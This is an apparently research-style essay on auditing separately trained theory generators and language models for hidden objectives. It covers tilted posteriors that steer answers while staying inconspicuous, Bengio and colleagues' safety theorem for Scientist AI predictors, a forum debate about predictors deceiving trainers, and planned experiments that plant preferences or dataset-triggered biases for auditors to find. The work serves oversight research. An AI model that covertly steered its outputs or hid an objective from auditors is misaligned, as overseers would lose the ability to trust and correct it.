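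The cooperative method ranks the generators and trains the highest-ranked one on the whole target. A classifier learns which positions that generator already covers, and the training loss drives lower-ranked generators away from them. The final pool weights each generator by the amount of reward it has captured. Both methods used the same number of generator updates, but the cooperative method needed extra computation for the classifier.

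Cooperation was less successful on harder problems. On an 81 by 81 grid with two rings, eight cooperating generators had an average distance of 0.33 from the target, compared with 0.61 for a single GFlowNet. The standard deviation across five seeds was about 0.26 for both. On a task with 128-bit strings, two cooperating generators found strings with higher rewards than an ordinary GFlowNet, but their distribution was slightly farther from the target (0.175 against 0.168).

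Younis and colleagues tested up to 64 generators on a plant-breeding problem in which 1,024 of about a million gene combinations are optimal. The generators drew 262 million samples between them, yet 64 independent generators together found only 31 per cent of the optima. A group that averaged its updates, and so behaved like one generator with very large batches, found 20 per cent. The team's own method, in which generators divide the space and exchange samples, found 39 per cent.

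These percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat. The total number of samples was fixed, so each of the 64 generators had only 4,000 training steps, compared with 128,000 for each generator in a group of two. The optima also have different rewards, so even a perfect generator would rarely produce some of them. Independent generators did almost as well as cooperating ones on one of the grid problems when trained with a loss that compares parts of a construction history as well as the whole.

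Cooperating generators are also unsuitable for the comparisons in the earlier sections, because they are designed to differ. In one test by Younis and colleagues, four generators each covered a different part of a landscape with 1,024 peaks, so a large difference between them was a sign that the method was working. Each generator alone was far from the full target, but their divergence from it when pooled was at least 50 times smaller than that of any single one.

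### Language models that propose hypotheses

Many systems for proposing scientific hypotheses use language models, which developers usually train to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer. Neither kind of training makes a model produce hypotheses in proportion to prior times likelihood, so the variety in its answers is not posterior spread. A difference between two models also does not show that either is in error, because they have no common target distribution.

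*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) moves a language model's proposals closer to a posterior. The model proposes rules for a text game, such as what makes a plant grow, and the same model then calculates how probable those rules make the recorded events. If a proposal makes the events more probable than the current rules do, the program accepts it. If it makes them a quarter as probable, the program accepts it one time in four. In the experiments, the program considered about five proposals for each new batch of events, and the accepted rules improved the model's predictions.

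This procedure, the Metropolis algorithm, samples from the posterior only when proposals are symmetric, meaning that the model proposes rules B when the current rules are A as often as it proposes A when they are B. Nothing guarantees that a language model will do this. If there are only two sets of rules, and the model proposes B from A ten times as often as A from B, the program's long-run odds of B against A will be ten times too high. A more general version of the algorithm corrects for this, but it requires the probability of each proposal. Neither version can accept a theory that the model never proposes, so two laboratories that use the same model to propose theories may miss the same ones.

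Using a different model may not help much. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology. Each model proposed ten hypotheses extending each paper. The researchers converted each hypothesis into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction.

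| | Same model | Models from different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Materials science | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Biology | 0.76 | 0.69 |

If distance is defined as 1 minus the similarity score, the average distance in materials science is 0.28 between two hypotheses from the same model and 0.36 between hypotheses from models of different companies. Two hypotheses from the same model are therefore, on average, nearly four-fifths as far apart as two from different companies' models. Bisht and colleagues also estimated the effective number of distinct hypotheses in a set of ten. This number rose from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology when the ten hypotheses came from ten different models instead of one.

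These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues described a similar pattern in creative writing as an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined that study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), partly using the original data, and found that two answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had used a baseline of only about 0.11, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts.

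Some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues counted a similarity above 0.8 as strong convergence, and 61 per cent of their pairs exceeded that threshold in one test. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent exceeded it. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the ideas directly. Rivers appeared in 90 per cent of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, while weaving appeared in only 3 per cent, so the answers had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives rather than two clusters.

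Hypotheses from different companies' models scored 0.64 and 0.69, below the typical score for different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' test. The prompts differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they are not enough to establish that the models proposed the same hypotheses. Comparing them with the scores for repeated answers from one model is more informative, because both sets of answers respond to the same paper.

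Even if the models were shown to lack variety, that would not establish whether they were wrong. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody collected human answers to the same prompts, so the models may reflect how people write. For scientific hypotheses, the missing comparison is with the posterior. If the evidence strongly favours one explanation, good generators should all produce it often.

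Bisht and colleagues suspect that models converge because developers train them on similar literature and then on the preferences of people who share the same consensus. They worry, for example, that models asked for new battery materials will keep suggesting the familiar families. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, since they did not compare models before and after preference training. They also cite an experiment in which a model acquired another model's systematic tendency by training only on number sequences the other had produced. Two generators with a common ancestor could therefore share a bias not visible in their training data.

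### Diffusion models and shared noise

Image generators offer a more direct way to compare separately trained models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. In many versions, the starting noise completely determines the image, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare the results. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two findings from 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on the same images turn the same noise into consistent outputs, even when the networks have different designs. They did not find such reproducibility in two older kinds of image generator. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that models trained on separate halves of a dataset could also produce very similar images.

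Some diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step, and in these the added noise matters more than the starting noise. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), two different models started from different noise. The similarity of their partly finished images rose to nearly 1 within about 20 steps when they received the same added noise, but stayed near 0 when the added noise differed.

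Sharing noise helps because it can remove posterior spread from the comparison. Suppose generators 1, 2 and 3 each turn a random number between 0 and 1 into a theory by dividing that range into intervals for W, X, Y and Z, in that order. Generator 1 produces W below 0.4, X from 0.4 to 0.7, Y from 0.7 to 0.9 and Z above 0.9. Generator 2 uses the same intervals, and generator 3 uses different ones. With separate random numbers, generator 1 differs from generator 2 in 70 per cent of trials and from generator 3 in 79 per cent. With a shared random number, it never differs from generator 2 but differs from generator 3 in 80 per cent of trials.

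If two generators given the same noise produce different theories in a fraction m of trials, the total variation distance between their distributions is at most m. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two generators give to any one set of theories. Only trials in which one generator's theory is in the set and the other's is not can contribute to that difference, and these make up at most m of all trials. Two generators that match in 95 per cent of trials are therefore at most 0.05 apart.

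A low rate of agreement proves much less. If generator 2 arranged its intervals in the order Z, Y, X, W, its distribution would stay the same, but it would differ from generator 1 in 80 per cent of trials. Separately trained GFlowNets could have this problem because they can build the same graph in different orders. One generator might use a random number to decide the arrow from A to B, while the other uses the same number for a different arrow. Separately trained diffusion models often learn nearly the same map from noise to image, but this is unusual, and theory generators may not share this property.

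Agreement between separately trained diffusion models can depend on the level of detail. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), researchers trained pairs of models on separate sets of face images and gave both the same corrupted images to restore. With at most 1,000 training images each, the models agreed on the coarse structure of heavily corrupted faces. On lightly corrupted faces, the similarity between their corrections fell towards 0, because each model pulled the image towards faces it had memorised. With 10,000 or more training images each, the similarity never fell below about 0.55.

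## Finding the cause of a systematic difference

Suppose a generator from another laboratory, the suspect, gives a hypothesis a clearly higher marginal probability than an auditor's own generators do. The suspect may not have reached its target in training, which is approximation error. Its developers may have used a different prior, dataset or likelihood, which would give it a different target. Or it may have a hidden objective and favour some theories because of what they imply.

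### How much ordinary runs differ

Before looking for a cause, the auditor needs to know how much generators differ when nothing is wrong. The auditor can measure this by training reference generators with the declared data, prior, likelihood, network design and amount of training, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the random choices during training.

Suppose ten reference generators give the hypothesis an average marginal of 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, and the suspect gives it 0.47. The auditor has drawn 1,000 theories from each. If sampling error were the only source of variation, the gap of 0.12 would have a standard error of 0.0165, making it more than seven standard errors wide. But judged by sampling error alone, nearly half of the reference generators would also differ significantly from the average of the others.

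It is more useful to ask whether another run of the same recipe could give 0.47. The standard error is then

0.04 × √(1 + 1/10) = 0.042

where the 1/10 allows for uncertainty in the average of ten runs. The gap is 2.9 of these standard errors. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, whose true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.028 to 0.073. Student's t distribution allows for this, and gives about a 2 per cent chance of a gap at least this large in either direction. An auditor who checked all 110 possible arrows between eleven proteins should expect about two such gaps from an innocent suspect. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent would require a gap of more than 0.22.

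Drawing more theories would hardly help, because removing all the sampling noise would only lower the standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.037. Training more reference generators would help more. If 50 of them had the same average and standard deviation, the chance of such a gap would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

These figures assume that marginals vary between runs roughly as a normal distribution, which fails when some runs find a peak and others miss it. Ranking the runs avoids this problem. A suspect generator with no systematic difference has a one in eleven chance of being the highest of eleven runs, whatever the distribution. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level therefore needs at least 19 reference generators. The same approach works for whole distributions if the auditor ranks each generator by its average distance from the others.

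None of this shows that 0.35 is correct. The reference generators share a recipe, so they may share an error that the suspect avoided.

### Steering as a tilted posterior

A simple model of a hidden objective multiplies the posterior probability of each theory by a factor that depends on how much the objective favours it:

q(t) ∝ p(t) × exp(b × u(t))

Here p is the posterior, u(t) is the preference, written as a score for each theory, and b is the strength of the preference. The result is called a tilted posterior, and it equals p when b = 0. Fornasiere and colleagues give a similar example with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. They do not count a classifier as goal-directed if its training only fits its observations, but they say that one with artificially doubled weight on one class "does have a preference".

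In the four-theory example, let u be 1 for theory Z and 0 for the others, and let b be log 2, which doubles the weight of Z. The probabilities change from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.36, 0.27, 0.18, 0.18). The total variation distance is only 0.08. Every sample is still a theory that the data support, so reading the samples one at a time would not reveal the change.

If u is 1 when a hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise, the tilt multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by exp(b). Doubling the odds moves a probability by at most 0.17, which happens when the probability goes from 0.41 to 0.59. In the example of the suspect, moving the marginal from 0.35 to 0.47 requires a b of 0.5.

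The tilt is also the least conspicuous way to steer by a given amount. Of all distributions with the same average of u, the tilted one has the smallest divergence from the posterior. To see this, note that log(q/p) equals b × u(t) minus a constant, so its average is the same under any distribution r with the same average of u. It follows that

divergence of r from p = divergence of r from q + divergence of q from p

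and the first term on the right is never negative. Both the doubling of Z and the suspect's shift cost only 0.03 nats.

### Reading the preference from the target

If the auditor can compute q(t) and the unnormalised target, taking logarithms of the tilted posterior gives

log q(t) − log(unnormalised target) = b × u(t) + constant

I will call the left side, which is minus the logarithm of the weight w(t), the residual. If the unnormalised targets for W, X, Y and Z are 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, and the generator samples in proportion to them but with Z's target doubled, the residual is 4.51 for W, X and Y and 5.20 for Z. The difference is 0.69, or log 2, so the residual shows which theory the generator favours and by how much. The residual cannot separate b from u, because a strong preference with small scores has the same effect as a weak one with large scores.

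Different assumptions leave residuals of the same kind.

| Cause | Residual, apart from a constant |
|---|---|
| Different prior | log(prior used / prior declared) |
| Measurement left out | −log(probability of that measurement under the theory) |
| Target raised to a power β | (β − 1) × log(unnormalised target) |
| Preference | b × u(t) |

In the earlier example, leaving out a measurement doubled the odds of X against W, which is exactly what a preference for X over W with b = log 2 does. The auditor can compute the residual each suspected mistake would produce and check whether it accounts for the observed one. For instance, if a laboratory used a prior that penalised arrows less than the laboratory had declared, the residual would rise steadily with the number of arrows.

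A prior that favours certain outcomes can be the same function as a preference for those outcomes, and then no calculation can distinguish them. The laboratory therefore has to declare its prior before the audit. A prior based on description length is easier to recognise because it gives different probabilities to a long and a short way of writing the same theory, which a preference about the world would not do.

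Assumptions matter most where the data cannot settle a question. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without either causal assumptions or actions. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects. Both points can be right, and two laboratories that choose different causal assumptions may disagree about which of two variables causes the other, however many observations they collect.

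In a Scientist AI, the same sentence might also come to have different meanings in two systems. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio was asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, and said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of unobserved statements would drift. Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest testing for this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. If rewording a question removes a gap between two systems' answers, the gap probably came from how they interpreted the question.

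If the target cannot be computed, the auditor can subtract a reference generator's log q(t) from the suspect's. The difference still contains the constant and the preference, but also the errors of both generators.

### Patterns left by ordinary error

A residual that follows a hypothesis does not prove that a generator has an objective. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) notes that shared parameters couple a GFlowNet's decisions across states. Suppose a network assigns slightly too much probability to adding the arrow from K to L at almost every graph where the arrow is allowed. Graphs that contain the arrow will then have higher residuals, much as they would if the network had an objective that favored them.

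Larger systems could show more complicated patterns. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network with limited computing power to underestimate the likelihood of theories that require a lot of computation to use. Quantum physics can in principle describe a large molecule, but the calculation is so demanding that the system would favour approximate theories from chemistry. A generator from a laboratory with less computing power would therefore sample chemical explanations more often than one from a laboratory with more, and would seem biased towards them when compared with the exact target.

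More training helps separate some of these causes. Suppose the auditor trains both recipes for one, four and sixteen times the original duration. If the gap falls from 0.12 to 0.06 to 0.03, it is approaching zero, as expected from approximation error. If it falls from 0.12 to 0.09 to 0.0825, it is approaching 0.08, which suggests that the targets differ. But a missed peak can also keep the gap constant until training happens to find it. The effect of a hidden objective may also fade, because the training loss penalises any departure from the target. A shrinking gap is therefore stronger evidence against different assumptions than against steering.

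Retraining with new seeds shows whether the recipe or a single run caused the gap. If ten new runs of the suspect generator's recipe average 0.35, the gap came from the original run, either through bad luck or because somebody altered the network afterwards. If they average 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the gap between the two recipes is 6.7 standard errors. That rules out luck, but the recipe could produce such a gap through a different prior, a peak that is hard for every run to reach, or an objective that it reliably trains into the network.

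The most direct evidence of steering would be a residual that correlates with the consequences of theories rather than with their difficulty. The auditor can test for this by comparing pairs of theories that have the same number of arrows, similar posterior probabilities and similar frequencies in training, but different implications for an outcome that might matter to a developer or a system. Approximation error should not consistently favour theories with one implication over theories with the other.

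Another option is to exchange the data in two columns and retrain. If the shape of the data causes the error, the error should move with the data. If the error stays with the column labelled "profit", for example, a preference is more plausible, though the network may treat some input positions differently. Exchanging several pairs of columns would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Swapping outcomes

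Bengio and colleagues formalize this idea as *consequence invariance*. They consider rearrangements of future outcomes that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and prove that the posterior gives the same answers after any such rearrangement, provided the question is rearranged too.

In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of a step up equals the system's published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is correct once published, so a Predictor could steer the number without making an error. The example has a mirror symmetry that swaps up with down and positive with negative, so consequence invariance requires the forecast probabilities of a rise at 5 and at −5 to add up to one. A Predictor that steers towards 10 from both 5 and −5 would break this rule, because both probabilities would have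 to be above one half.

A Predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. The paper also describes the property as a specification rather than a practical test of a finished system, since the tester must first find a symmetry that moves the relevant events. Finding one is easier with small causal graphs, because the auditor can choose both the variables and the data.

### What the 2026 safety theorem proves

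Bengio and colleagues then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. In their design, a guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail, rather than deploying a system that never answers, still raises the posterior log-odds of the harm by more than a second limit.

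The proof sorts Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Within each band the dangerous fraction is at most C × R, so the average over bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The bound is simple to derive if C is finite and training reaches no kind of Predictor that was impossible at the start. It is difficult to show that C × R is small, and the paper acknowledges that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

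They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor screens replies from a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio makes a similar calculation for the board game Go, where random play would have a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning if it had to find about 100 moves, each with a probability of 1 per cent.

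The guardrail's design adds some support, because it compares the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it does not. A Predictor that halved the odds of harm in every situation would lower both by the same amount, so the difference between them would not change. The Predictor's errors can defeat the guardrail only if they depend on which answer the system releases.

The weak point in the intuition behind a small R is that it relies on something like independence between errors. The paper describes its figure as only illustrative and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but neural networks reuse the same parameters for many questions. If one faulty internal feature caused all 10,000 errors, and one Predictor in 100 had that feature, the dangerous fraction would be 1 per cent.

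An appendix to the paper illustrates this dependence by treating a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with many dimensions, only a few of which matter for the harm. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, ten of them harmful, and a Predictor is dangerous if at least a tenth of its squared error lies in those ten. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is 1 per cent, and the chance of reaching a tenth is below 10⁻³¹ by the paper's formula. But if errors in the harmful dimensions are typically ten times as large as in the others, because the loss barely penalises them, the average share is about half and the typical Predictor is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens when harmful errors line up with such "flat" directions.

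They argue that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training could then concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident, if something available to the training algorithm, such as the size of the gradients, happened to distinguish them. They suggest checking whether such quantities predict stand-ins for danger among Predictors with similar losses.

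The theorem suggests comparing a suspect generator with reference generators that have similar loss, because a suspect with a higher loss will usually differ more from them, whatever the reason. When the losses are equal, the auditor can check whether the suspect's errors form a more harmful pattern than usual.

The paper also proposes using independent starting points and training runs to look for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would do little to support it, because even 100 safe runs show only that the dangerous fraction is probably below 3 per cent.

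The theorem excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It does not imply that separately trained networks will agree, or that a difference between them comes from a hidden objective. It assumes that nobody engineered the prior or the data to steer the posterior. If somebody did, every correctly trained network would have the same bias, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Could a predictor hide its objective during training?

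*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, another LessWrong post, argues that training on fixed data may not be enough to prevent steering. A very general predictor makes many internal decisions, such as what to pay attention to, and training shapes them all to serve the training objective. The post suggests that once the predictor can manipulate people or hack its own hardware, it would naturally generalise to using those abilities for the same objective.

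A commenter replies that steering reduces accuracy. An early version of such a predictor would sometimes mistake training for deployment and distort a forecast, and training would then weaken whatever caused the distortion. The author answers that the predictor would behave like a harmless one throughout training, at first out of ignorance and later out of deception. The commenter responds that a predictor that crashes after deployment would have the same training record, and asks why training should produce the deceptive one in particular.

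Neither side offers an experiment. I think the commenter asks the right question, since perfect behaviour in training is compatible with almost anything afterwards. But if such a predictor existed, it would have no unusual residual on questions like those in its training data, so the auditor would have to find other questions on which it behaves differently.

Bengio and colleagues address the related worry that a network might contain a hidden optimiser with its own goal. They argue that such an optimiser would have to either show up in the system's written explanations or cause a sustained pattern of errors, which the loss penalises and the theorem treats as rare. They concede that the explanations may be incomplete, because a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

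### Questions on which disagreement means little

Two generators can disagree on a question with an impossible premise even if their distributions over graphs are identical, because the question has no correct answer. For example, no acyclic graph contains arrows both from K to L and from L to K. If asked how often M responds in graphs that contain both arrows, one generator might answer 0.1 and the other 0.9.

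Questions about extremely unlikely conditions are nearly as bad. Suppose two generators each give X a probability of one in a million, but one gives Y a 90 per cent probability when X is true and the other gives it 10 per cent. Their conditional probabilities differ by 0.8, yet the total variation distance between the generators can be as small as 0.0000008. An auditor should therefore report the probability of the condition beside any conditional comparison.

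In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that any forecast may satisfy the training objective if the imagined world where the AI's answer has no effect contradicts the training data. This can happen even with questions that look sensible, so a single disagreement on such a question is not evidence of error. But a system whose answers to these questions always pushed people towards the same outcome would deserve attention, because a hidden objective could influence those answers without any training penalty.

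Differences between Explainers can also be harmless, because nothing requires an Explainer to propose statements in proportion to their posterior probability.

Suppose the Predictor gives statement S a probability of 0.3, and gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.9 if S is true and 0.2 if it is false. Averaging over S gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If the Predictor also answers 0.41 without considering S, it doesn't matter how often an Explainer proposes S. If it instead answers 0.30 without considering S, its average answer is 0.31 with an Explainer that proposes S in 10 per cent of its attempts and 0.40 with one that proposes it in 90 per cent. The auditor can tell which case applies by swapping the Explainers while keeping the Predictors fixed. If the answers stay the same, the difference in proposals does not matter for that question.

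### Planting a known preference

The best check on these methods would be to plant a known preference in a theory generator and see whether an auditor could recover it. I'm not sure anyone has done this. The closest GFlowNet experiment in the earlier sections is by da Silva and colleagues, who trained two variants that provably had the wrong target, though because of a missing constraint rather than a preference.

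Causal graphs with five variables would suit such an experiment, because a computer can list all 29,281 of them. The experimenters would multiply the usual reward for each graph by exp(b × u), where u is 1 if a path of arrows leads from K to L and 0 otherwise. With a positive b, this would favor theories in which acting on K changes L. They could choose a dataset for which the correct marginal probability of such a path is near 0.35, so that b = 0.5 would raise it to 0.47.

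The experimenters would train ten generators for each of several values of b, including zero, and add decoys with no preference. Some decoys would stop training early or explore too little, while others would use a different prior or leave out some of the data. The auditor would receive the declared recipe and the trained networks, but not the labels. The experimenters would then score how often the auditor named the right cause, how closely the estimated preference matched the planted one, and how often the auditor reported a preference in a generator that had none.

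If runs varied as much as in the earlier example, a single suspect would need b of about 0.4 to stand out from ten reference generators at the 5 per cent level. Averaging ten suspects with the same preference would lower the required b to about 0.16. Residuals might reveal weaker preferences, since at this size a program can compute q(t) exactly for every graph.

Graphs with more arrows tend to contain more paths, so a generator that merely adds too many arrows could seem to favour the path from K to L. It would help to check for this by comparing the residuals of graphs with that path to those of graphs with a path from L to K. Exchanging the two labels turns one set of graphs into the other, so both sets have the same numbers of arrows.

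This version plants the preference in the reward, so training maintains it. A harder test would continue training the finished generators on the honest reward. If the tilt faded as fast as ordinary errors, that would support the argument that training removes steering. If it lasted much longer, the experimenters could look for the parts of the graph space that training no longer reached.

The hardest test would use a network that takes a dataset as input and gives biased answers only for certain datasets, such as those in which K has an unusually high average. If one dataset in 100 triggers the bias, an auditor has to try about 300 random datasets for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that triggers it.
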